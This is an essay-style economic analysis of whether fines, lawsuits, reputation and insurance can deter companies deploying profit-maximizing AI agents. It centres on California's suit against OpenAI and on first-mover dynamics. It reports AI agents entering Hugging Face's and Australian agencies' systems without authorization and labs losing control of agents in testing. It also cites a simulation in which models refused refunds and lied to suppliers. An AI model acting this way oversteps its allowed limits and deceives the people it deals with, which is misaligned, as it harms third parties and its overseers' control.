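The investigations are at an early stage. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that an FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. Because the FTC's inquiry also covers OpenAI's rivals, the Senate inquiry is more likely to weaken OpenAI's position against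 them.

OpenAI apologized to Australia and named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Within a week, Kitson reported that OpenAI had notified a sixth government body and that a hearing in Sydney would follow.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models, and let agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of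 people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit. The total includes incidents that were not attacks. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it.

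OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's allegations remain unproven.

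California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations and fined both defendants for each, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI would earn that in about three minutes at the $70 billion annual run rate reported in September, or about four minutes at $50 billion, which is probably closer to the actual rate.

However, the court decides what counts as a violation, and it may count far more than 80. The table shows how the total changes with the number of violations. The counts are illustrations, not predictions, and each total assumes that both defendants pay for every violation.

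| What the court might count | Violations | Total penalty | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Each organization notified | 100 | $500,000 | 5 minutes |
| Each recorded action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 15 hours |
| Each of a million misled customers | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 37 days |

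The first three rows concern what the agents did, and even the largest of them would barely affect OpenAI. Only the last would hurt the company, and it depends on the claim that OpenAI misled its customers. A million customers is about 1% of the people who pay for ChatGPT. To win, California would presumably have to show that OpenAI's safety statements reached those customers and were misleading, which is a different question from whether its agents broke into Hugging Face.

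The state also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state may recover little, because OpenAI as a whole makes no profit. It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, on the adjusted measure reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. A court could still find that a particular practice was profitable, but it would be hard to determine how much OpenAI gained from unsafe testing.

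Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works could matter more than any of these payments. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the suit would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has already done much of this, so an order might only make those choices binding. But if the order slowed each training run, it would delay OpenAI, and not Anthropic or Google, for as long as it stayed in force. Unlike a fine, it would reduce OpenAI's advantage in every later round of competition, although, like most penalties for early gains, it would come late.

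### Did customers leave?

Most of the harm fell on third parties, such as the Australian agencies, which had little or no business to take away from OpenAI. Any loss of customers would have to come from people who were not harmed but decided that the company had become too risky or careless to deal with.

OpenAI's revenue figures show little sign of a financial cost in the months after the breach. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. That implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, the last before the breach, or about $27 billion a year. By mid-August, reports put the annual run rate above $40 billion, and OpenAI told investors that it was about $50 billion at the end of September. PYMNTS reported that the number of paying ChatGPT users also rose slightly,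 to about 100 million.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI's revenue collapsed as the disclosures piled up. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, a figure that was widely reported. The $50 billion reported for November is more than a quarter lower. But the company's own figure for the end of September was already $50 billion, so the two reports probably counted different things.

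OpenAI's revenue growth stopped in the fourth quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this largely to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Consumers and business customers increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected. The article does not mention the incidents as a cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that Google's new Neon model has been gaining market share and that Anthropic is strong among business customers.

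The timing also suggests that customers were responding to the product rather than to safety worries. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and its business sales more than doubled over the following two months. If safety worries had driven customers away, some of the damage would probably have shown by September. However, the successful launch of GPT-6 and aggressive price cuts may have hidden a loss of trust during the third quarter. Large companies may also take months to change suppliers, and many of the disclosures came only in late September and October.

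OpenAI has also had to accept worse terms, which could be a sign of a reputational penalty. It cut its prices, but Bloomberg describes the cuts as part of its effort to catch up with Anthropic. It also reduced its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, from the roughly $1.4 trillion that Bloomberg earlier reported it had sought in September. Investors told the Journal that they worry about the company's financial health, with good reason, since it loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue. The incidents and lawsuits might explain some of the worse terms, but no public evidence separates their effect from other causes.

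OpenAI is privately held, so it had no public share price for California's suit to affect. Shares in AI companies fell on December 4, when Nvidia lost 8% and the computing provider CoreWeave 12%. Forlini links this to news of OpenAI's stalled revenue and to a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before, not to the incidents.

Anthropic is a better, though imperfect, test of how investors react. It had disclosed its own breaches in July, and in November it still raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Its shares fell below the offering price at first, but by early December they were 45% above it. Its third-quarter revenue rose about 47%, to $17 billion, almost the same rate as OpenAI's. Investors thought either that the breaches didn't matter much or that other laboratories would have the same problem.

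The second possibility matters for the argument about defectors. A customer who wants to leave OpenAI over its agents' behavior has to find a supplier with a better record, and the obvious alternatives have reported incidents of their own. Pusateri's defense, that every major laboratory has found the same problem, also gives customers a reason to stay. A true defector, a company that deployed reckless agents while its competitors had clean records, could not use that defense. The absence of a customer backlash against OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that a defector would escape one.

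### Who could absorb the same costs?

At the end of September, OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. The log review costs about 0.4% of its revenue. The company would stay in business even after a penalty at the high end of what a court might impose.

Most companies that deploy agents have no such cushion. If a hypothetical supplier with $10 million in annual sales had to spend $1 million on investigators, lawyers and notices after its agent broke into a customer's database, it would lose a tenth of its revenue, nearly 30 times the share that the log review costs OpenAI. It might also lose the customer, because small suppliers are easier to replace than leading AI models.

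Smaller companies are also less likely to discover what their agents have done. OpenAI took months to find most of the 19 incidents it had disclosed by mid-October, although it has the staff and computing power to search 50 petabytes of records. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, cites testimony to Congress that many leading laboratories rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A small deployer may lack even that monitoring. If its agent takes something from a third party and neither side notices, the company pays nothing, and r is zero for that incident whatever the law provides.

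## What happens when gains come early and penalties late?

A court may take years to rule on a case such as California's suit against OpenAI, and the company goes on earning revenue in the meantime. The standard economic theory of punishment leaves out this delay and compares a single gain with a single penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Let p be the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the income from the offense and U the offender's utility. The offender then expects

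pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf, so the offense stops being profitable once the expected penalty, pf, exceeds the gain, Y. If false reviews of the café next door bring the snack shop $5,000 and its owner has a one-in-four chance of conviction, any fine above $20,000 should be enough to deter the offense.

Such an offender responds only to the product of p and f, so a government could save money by convicting half as many people and doubling the fine. Becker pointed out that this fails with offenders who enjoy risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment. The evidence he cited on serious crimes in the US fits that pattern. He aimed to minimize the combined cost of the harm, of catching offenders and of punishing them, rather than to deter every offense.

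### Adding time to Becker's rule

An agent that cuts corners usually earns somewhat more each month than a restrained agent until somebody stops it. The extra profit may grow if the company reinvests it. The following model is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature.

A company that defects earns an extra profit of π a year, which grows at rate g. A penalty F arrives at a yearly rate h and ends the extra profit. If h = 0.25, the penalty has about a 22% chance of arriving in any one year, and the average wait is four years. The company discounts future money at rate r, so a dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today.

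The chance that the penalty has not arrived by year t is e^(−ht). To value the gain, one multiplies the profit in each future year, πe^(gt), by that chance and by the discount, then adds up the years. As long as g is less than r + h, the total is

π/(r + h − g).

The same method gives the cost of the penalty today:

hF/(r + h).

The penalty deters if it costs more than the gain is worth, which means

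F > π(r + h) / [h(r + h − g)].

If the extra profit doesn't grow, this reduces to hF > π, which is Becker's rule applied year by year. With π = $10 million and h = 0.25, F has to exceed $40 million. The company's discount rate, r = 0.10, makes no difference because discounting reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion.

Growth in the extra profit matters far more. At 30% a year, F has to exceed $280 million. The table gives the break-even penalty in millions of dollars, with π and r unchanged.

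| Growth of extra profit | 10-year average wait (h = 0.1) | 4-year average wait (h = 0.25) | 2-year average wait (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 56 | 24 |
| 20% | No fixed penalty is enough | 93 | 30 |
| 30% | No fixed penalty is enough | 280 | 40 |
| 40% | No fixed penalty is enough | No fixed penalty is enough | 60 |

Once g reaches r + h, the expected gain is infinite and no fixed penalty is large enough to deter. This also undermines the cheap policy of convicting few offenders and fining them heavily. Without growth, a regulator who works half as fast can make up for it by doubling the penalty. At 30% growth, no fixed penalty can make up for halving h from 0.25 to 0.125, while doubling h to 0.5 reduces the penalty needed to a seventh of what it was at 0.25.

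No company's profit grows by 40% a year forever, so the infinite gains are an artifact of the model. If the extra profit grew at that rate for five years and then stayed level, the break-even penalty at h = 0.25 would be about $131 million. Legislators might think that excessive because it is 13 times the first year's extra profit, but it is less than two years of extra profit once growth stops.

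### Fines that grow with the gain

The problem disappears if the penalty grows as fast as the gain. At h = 0.25, a defector breaks even when the fine is four times the current year's extra profit, whatever the growth rate. But a court would struggle to measure the extra profit, so some laws tie the maximum fine to turnover, a company's total sales. A defector whose extra profit is 2% of its turnover breaks even at a fine of 8% of turnover. If its agents improve and the extra profit rises to 5%, the break-even fine rises to 20%, and a legal maximum of, say, 10% would no longer deter it.

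Without such a rule, fines may not rise in proportion to company size. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found that US companies' penalties for environmental violations were not significantly related to company size and were very hard to predict. A penalty of the same dollar amount is a smaller share of a large company's income, so punishment may become less of a burden to a defector as it grows.

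Economists have also argued against fining large companies more for the same act. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, starts from the usual conclusion that the expected punishment should equal the damage, whoever the offender is. He shows that this is a special case of a more general rule, in which the right punishment also depends on the cost of deterring one more crime and can be higher or lower than the damage.

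A fine based on damage can still grow with the company. If the snack shop's owner opens 1,000 shops and the agent in each one posts false reviews of the café next door, the total damage is 1,000 times as large, and so is the fine. It keeps pace with profit as long as the harm grows as fast as profit does and someone counts the damage to every café.

### Managers who leave first

The people who choose to deploy a maximizing agent may leave before the penalty arrives. With h = 0.25, a manager who leaves after three years has a 47% chance (e^(−0.75)) of missing it.

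This doesn't necessarily make the manager more reckless than the owners, because leaving also means missing the later profits. Suppose the manager gets a fixed share of each year's extra profit and would pay the same share of any penalty that came before they left. Without growth, the break-even penalty is still $40 million. At 30% growth it is $60 million, far below the company's $280 million, because most of the gains from growth come after the third year.

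The danger comes from paying managers early for profits expected later. A manager who sells shares at a price that reflects ten years of expected growth has collected most of the gain, and the buyer bears the penalty. Deterrence then depends on whether regulators pursue people who have left the company.

### Who punishes what

Becker's rule covers any kind of cost, including lost business. Evidence from share prices suggests that companies lose a lot when they harm some victims, but almost nothing beyond what a court orders when they harm others.

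Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. For each company, they added up the share price movements beyond those of the market on the days when news of the case came out. They then subtracted the legal penalties and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price from the total loss, and attributed the rest to lost reputation.

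The average company lost 38% of its market value. Lost reputation accounted for two-thirds of that, the correction of the false accounts for about a quarter, and legal penalties for less than 9%. Those penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar of inflated value, the company lost that dollar and another $3.08.

On these figures, if a company that escapes detection keeps the inflated dollar and one that is caught ends up $3.08 worse off, cheating pays only when the chance of detection is below about one in four. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that chance by comparing enforcement cases with the number of companies that restated their accounts. They put it at roughly 40%, or 80% if half of the restatements were innocent. They call these very rough estimates, since nobody knows how many companies cheat undetected.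 But if they are even nearly right, cheating was a bad bet for shareholders, and the managers either misjudged the odds or expected to gain personally. The authorities did pursue individuals, naming 2,381 people in the 585 cases.

The reputational penalty also arrived much sooner than the legal one. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first revealing event, such as the company's admission of an accounting irregularity. The enforcement period lasted more than 50 months on average. In the model, investors' reaction raises h, and most of F arrives at once.

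The method is weak in one respect, because the researchers attributed to lost reputation any loss they couldn't explain otherwise. If investors also marked a company down because its managers would be busy with lawsuits, that loss would count as reputation. Still, the estimate is 7.5 times the size of the legal penalties, so it could be much too high and lost reputation would still exceed them.

By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties. According to a summary of the research by the investment company Mirova, which has the same title, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. The estimated reputational loss was about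 a fifth of the fall in value, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The fall tracked the size of the eventual fine or damages, not the type of harm or the cost of the cleanup.

The sample ends before social media and before many investors considered environmental records, so the public might punish polluters more today. However, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data and found that share prices fell by less than before and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

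The difference probably comes from who is harmed. Investors misled by false accounts can sell their shares or demand a higher return, whereas people who live beside a polluted river usually have no business with the polluter to withdraw. The same reasoning leads to a prediction about agents.

| What the agent does | Who is harmed | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Books sham sales | Investors | Fall in share price as soon as the news comes out |
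| Refuses refunds | Customers | Lost sales and reversed card charges within weeks |
| Invents quotes from rivals | Suppliers | Worse terms, if the suppliers find out |
| Posts false reviews or breaks into another company's systems | Third parties | Damages or fines, perhaps years later |

For third-party harm, r, the share of the harm that returns to the deployer, consists mostly of what courts and regulators impose. OpenAI's revenue grew after the Hugging Face breach, which fits this pattern. Delay raises the share that must return to deter defection. In the example of the false reviews, the shop gained $5,000 and the café lost $50,000, so defection became unprofitable once more than 10% of the harm returned. If the fine comes four years later on average, it has to be $7,000 to outweigh an immediate gain of $5,000, and the threshold rises to 14%.

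### Growing too popular to ban

So far h has been constant, but some companies try to reduce it by growing. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for running a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports site DraftKings.

In a summary published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), Pollman and Barry describe companies that use three tactics. The companies operate in legal gray areas or break the law outright, asking forgiveness instead of permission. They try to become "too big to ban" before regulators can act. They mobilize their users as a political force. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel paid millions of dollars to settle investigations, in effect as part of the price of entering the market, and their users helped to secure laws that let them operate.

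Suppose a defecting company faces h = 0.25 for three years and is then too popular for anyone to penalize. It has a 47% chance of never paying a penalty, the same as the manager who leaves. Even if its extra profit never grows, the break-even penalty rises from $40 million to about $115 million, because a company that gets through the three years keeps earning that profit permanently.

Not everyone regards this as a failure of the law. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that such lawbreaking can create opportunities for democratic feedback, since the public may no longer want some of the rules the companies break. Uber also didn't simply escape regulation in the US. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, followed the disputes through cities, state legislatures and courts, and found a pattern that existing models of regulation don't describe.

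Few companies that deploy maximizing agents could copy Uber's strategy. Customers will campaign for cheap rides, but they are unlikely to defend a snack shop that posts false reviews. Regulators can also ban a practice without closing the company, which gives users little reason to protest. The strategy is more plausible for a large company whose agents lower prices for millions of customers while the harm falls on suppliers or strangers.

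### Companies that cannot pay

A penalty deters a company only up to the amount the company can lose. Shareholders in a limited company can lose what they invested but do not normally have to pay its debts, so a $280 million penalty deters a company with $50 million in assets no more than a $50 million penalty would. In the model with h = 0.25, no penalty can deter that company if its extra profit grows by more than 7% a year. The company would have more to lose if it kept its profits, but it can pay them out to shareholders as it earns them.

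Large companies can run out of money too. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites insurers who think the biggest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that the biggest developers could cover many claims, but a major incident could exceed a company's financial buffers. The threat of a later payment is therefore weakest for the worst harms, which call for the largest payments.

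### New liability rules in Europe

Lawmakers can strengthen late penalties by making claims easier to win. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a product defective if the company does not. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive removes the old limits on total liability. In the model, easier claims raise h and removing the limits raises F.

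But the directive doesn't cover most of the harm a maximizing business agent is likely to do. Only individuals can claim, so the café could not. Legal 500 also notes that the rules cover only products that reach the market after the deadline. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client. A shop that uses an agent to run its own business doesn't sell the agent, so the directive mainly concerns builders and sellers rather than deployers.

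Implementation is also uneven. Germany had made significant progress by late October and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported five days before the deadline that Ireland had not yet published a draft law.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of the European Parliament renewed calls for such rules after the agent incidents of 2026. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a split among lawmakers over whether to bring them back.

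Italy has gone further than the EU directive. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, its Decree 160/2026, in force since September 30, gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption that the system caused the harm unless the company can show otherwise, and the right to claim directly from the company's liability insurer. An Italian café would therefore have a better chance of recovering its losses, and might still be paid if the shop went bankrupt.

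### Insurance as an early cost

Insurance can turn a late, uncertain penalty into an early, certain cost. To insure fully against damages of $40 million arriving at h = 0.25, a company would pay a fair premium of $10 million a year. That equals the entire extra profit in the example without growth, and the company pays it from the first year, whether or not the manager plans to leave. An insurer can also pay claims that would otherwise bankrupt the company.

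Insurance deters defection only if insurers charge more for a maximizing agent than for a bounded one. If both cost the same to insure, the premium doesn't change A(t), the defector's lead over its restrained rivals. Insurance could even encourage defection, because the insurer then pays for most of the damage.

Insurers have so far concentrated on limiting their own exposure. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The first removes coverage for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to claims over a company's products and completed work. Personal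 and advertising injury normally includes claims that a company disparaged a competitor, so a snack shop with either of the first two exclusions might have to pay for the false reviews itself.

Other insurers have written broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It adds that such wording may backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to policies that protect directors and to those that cover professional errors.

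Even without an exclusion, a policy may not pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, considers the Hugging Face attack. The victim's own cyber insurance would probably pay, since such policies usually cover unauthorized access whoever is responsible. The operator's cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability to the victim, and its professional errors policy would generally require the operator itself to have done something wrong. If the victim's insurer pays and doesn't recover the money from the operator, the loss passes to another third party and the operator pays nothing.

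An exclusion by itself leaves the company facing the same late penalty, perhaps without the money to pay it. The company pays early only if it buys specialist cover, whether by choice or because its customers or lenders insist. Large specialist policies are still scarce. The Hindustan Times article reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That would be ample for the snack shop, but the head of Testudo, a UK company that insures AI risks, says the multibillion-dollar cover the largest AI companies want does not exist.

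Insurers could also make managers bear some of the cost. According to the same article, David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some cases be able to deny cover to a company's directors if a safety problem had been reported internally. The risk of losing their personal protection would give directors a reason to act on such a report while still in the job.

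Another drawback of blanket exclusions as a deterrent is that they apply to any use of AI, so a company with carefully bounded agents loses the same cover as one whose agents pursue sales without limits. Specialist policies are more promising because insurers often price them by testing the system in simulations. An insurer could run a shop's agent through simulated refund requests and supplier negotiations, then charge more if it refused every refund or invented quotes. The shop would then start paying for that behavior before the agent dealt with real customers.

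## Do early gains compound into a lasting lead?

In the model of late penalties, the break-even fine rose from $40 million to $280 million when the defector's extra profit grew 30% a year. Whether fines can deter a defector therefore depends on whether its extra profit grows that way. It will if the money earned this year buys a larger advantage next year, but not if the defector earns the same small extra amount each year until a competitor copies it.

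### The size and length of a lead

Suppose a defector's sales grow at a continuous rate g_D and its rivals' combined sales at g_R. If s is the defector's share of the market, its share odds, s/(1 − s), are its sales divided by everyone else's. The odds grow at the difference between the two rates, Δ = g_D − g_R:

s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = e^(Δt) × s(0)/(1 − s(0)).

A company with 10% of the market has odds of 1/9 and needs odds of 1 to reach half. With an edge of Δ a year, that takes (ln 9)/Δ years, or about 2.2/Δ, which is 22 years for an edge of 0.1 and 2.2 years for an edge of 1.0.

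This assumes that nobody copies the defector. If rivals match an edge of 1.0 after four months, the defector's odds grow by a factor of only e^(1/3), or 1.4, and its share rises from 10% to about 13% and stops there. The table shows the final share for other edges and delays, also starting from 10%.

| Edge per year | Copied after 4 months | Copied after 1 year | Copied after 3 years | Time to reach half if never copied |
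|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 15.5% | 33.2% | 4.4 years |
| 1.0 | 13.4% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 2.2 years |

Only the size of the edge multiplied by its duration matters, so an edge of 0.1 that lasts three years has about the same effect as an edge of 1.0 that lasts four months.

The vending simulation gives a rough idea of how large an edge ruthlessness could provide. Suppose a company could reinvest its whole balance every year at the same rate of return. Refusing refunds raised Opus 5's balance by about 1.5%, an edge of 0.015, which would take almost 150 years to carry a company from 10% of the market to half. Lying to a soda supplier was worth perhaps $1,260 of Opus 5.5's $9,235, an edge of about 0.15, which would take 15 years. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, amounts to an edge of 0.52, which would take a little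 over four years. These times are all underestimates, because one vending machine can sell a limited number of sodas and its owner would soon run out of good places to put another.

### What could make the edge grow

A defector with a constant advantage over its rivals grows, but it doesn't get better at competing. Defection reinforces itself only if the resulting lead increases that advantage, which could happen in several ways, each with its own requirements.

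| What feeds the lead | What it requires | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvested profit | Good uses for more money, and rivals who can't raise as much from investors | The most profitable company |
| Economies of scale | A cost per sale that keeps falling as sales grow | The largest company |
| Network effects | Customers who value a product more when others use it | The company with the most users |
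| Data from use | Records that still teach the agent something and that rivals lack | The company with the most customers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A company that builds its own models, and research gains that outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements | The company with the best models |

Scale, network effects and data mostly favor a company that is already large. They put a defector with 10% of the market at a disadvantage until it catches up with its biggest rival, but they help the biggest company from the start if it defects.

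*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes how Samsung was first to market with successive generations of memory chips. It had little price competition at the start of each generation, and it spent the high profits from that period on getting to the next one first. The strategy depended on early profits and on a new race every few years. Profit matters less where investors will fund unprofitable companies. OpenAI, for example, loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and still trains new models.

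The gains from more data tend to diminish. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues found, a company with ten million customer comparisons could gain only about 8% more than a company with one million. Fresh data may be worth more in a market where prices and tastes change quickly, but old data also loses its value there.

### How a market locks in

Network effects can produce the most durable leads. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how in *Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that became *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next customer.

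Suppose each customer values one of two products $95 more than the other, and each earlier customer adds $10 to a product's value. At first everyone buys their favorite, so the lead goes up and down like a series of coin tosses. Once one product is ten customers ahead, its network is worth $100 more than the other's, so every later customer buys it, even those who would naturally prefer the other. If the products start level, reaching that lead takes 100 customers on average, and either product may win.

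A defector that enters eight customers behind has a 10% chance of winning this market. If its agents cut costs enough to lower its price by $20, it can lock in the market with a lead of eight customers, while its rival needs a lead of twelve. The defector's chance of winning then rises to 20%. If it had started level, the same discount would have given it a 60% chance. Network effects therefore magnify a small early advantage but do little for a company that gains it late.

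Late penalties also become less effective as the winner's lead grows. When the winner is 50 customers ahead, a regulator would have to tax it more than $405 a sale to win back even the people who naturally prefer its rival. When it is 100 ahead, the tax would have to exceed $905. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily undo such a lead, and that customers who anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in more likely.

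The model assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price strategically. In a real market, a losing company could cut its price to keep competing. The model's result also requires the network's value to keep growing as users join. If that value leveled off at $90 in the example, it would never outweigh the $95 preference, and the two products would share the market. Technologies that become more expensive as they spread, such as hydroelectric dams once the best sites are taken, also share the market.

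Critics also question how much harm lock-in does. A discussion on FindLaw notes that economists use the term to mean being stuck with something inferior when better options exist. That standard suits a comparison of products, but a defector's product may be as good as anyone's. The defector is the worse option because it harms suppliers and third parties, and customers don't weigh that harm when they choose.

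Most businesses that could hand their operations to an agent have weak network effects. A customer of the snack shop doesn't benefit when the shop gains other customers. The effects would be much stronger for a company whose agents ran a marketplace, because buyers and sellers attract each other.

### What happened to companies that moved first

During the dot-com boom of the 1990s, many companies and investors raced to be first into new markets without asking what would keep them ahead. Lieberman and Montgomery argue that an early start gives a company only a chance of a lasting advantage, which has to come from technology the company can keep to itself, scarce resources it can secure early, customers' switching costs, or network effects.

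Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, questioned early evidence that moving first almost guaranteed an advantage. In a widely used database of businesses, pioneers held an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. They pointed out that the database contained only companies that had survived, and that each company had classified itself. More than half claimed to be pioneers.

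Golder and Tellis instead used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had disappeared. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led the market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), they rarely failed, and their average market share was almost three times the pioneers'. In mainframe computers, for example, Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

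The results depend partly on where researchers draw the boundaries of a market. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a follower in copiers, although it pioneered plain-paper copiers. They also warn that companies that move first may succeed because they were already more capable. The same problem affects any comparison between a defector and its rivals, since the companies willing to give an agent free rein may also be the best at using agents.

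A lead can last for decades when the product hardly changes. Of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923, including Ivory soap and Gold Medal flour, 19 were still first in 1983. Leads are less secure where products keep improving. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which tested its model on 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often where later versions were much better than earlier ones.

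Copying can also cost less than innovating. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from the early 1980s in which imitators duplicated patented innovations for about 65% of the original cost, and had copied 60% of them within four years. A defector that held an edge of 0.5 for four years would grow from 10% of the market to 45%, so a delay that long would still leave it with most of the gain. But Lieberman and Montgomery report that imitation has become faster since then, and a maximizing instruction takes one sentence to copy, though rivals may not want to copy it.

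A temporary lead can make defection worthwhile. One study found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. If a penalty takes four years to arrive on average, a defector whose profits followed that pattern would collect most of its gains before the penalty.

### Leads among AI companies

The AI industry has some of the fastest growth on record, so if early leads compound in any industry, they should compound quickly in this one. OpenAI grew nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, which is a continuous rate of about 1.6 a year. A company growing that fast would have a growth rate 1.0 higher than rivals growing at 0.6.

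But Anthropic grew almost as fast from a larger base. Its share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 63% in both the second and third quarters. OpenAI opened the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT, but Anthropic, which entered later, now earns more. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but there is no sign that either company's lead was compounding, and OpenAI's growth stalled soon afterwards.

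The technical lead has also moved quickly from one model to another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the vending simulation in July, but by September GPT-6 Astra had beaten it by 39%. A company that put Opus 5 in charge of its business in July would have had the best available agent for about two months. Its rivals could then have bought a better one and, unlike Samsung's rivals, would not have needed to build a factory.

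Followers also have a cost advantage when they train their own models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A company that reaches the leader's current level a year later therefore needs only a third as much, provided it can learn of the improvements. A company four months behind needs about 69%, close to the share of the original cost that imitators of patented products used to pay. The leader keeps improving in the meantime, so these savings make it cheaper to follow but no easier to overtake.

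### When AI speeds up AI research

The leader could pull away from its followers if its models helped it build better models faster than anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when this feedback would keep progress accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and computers.

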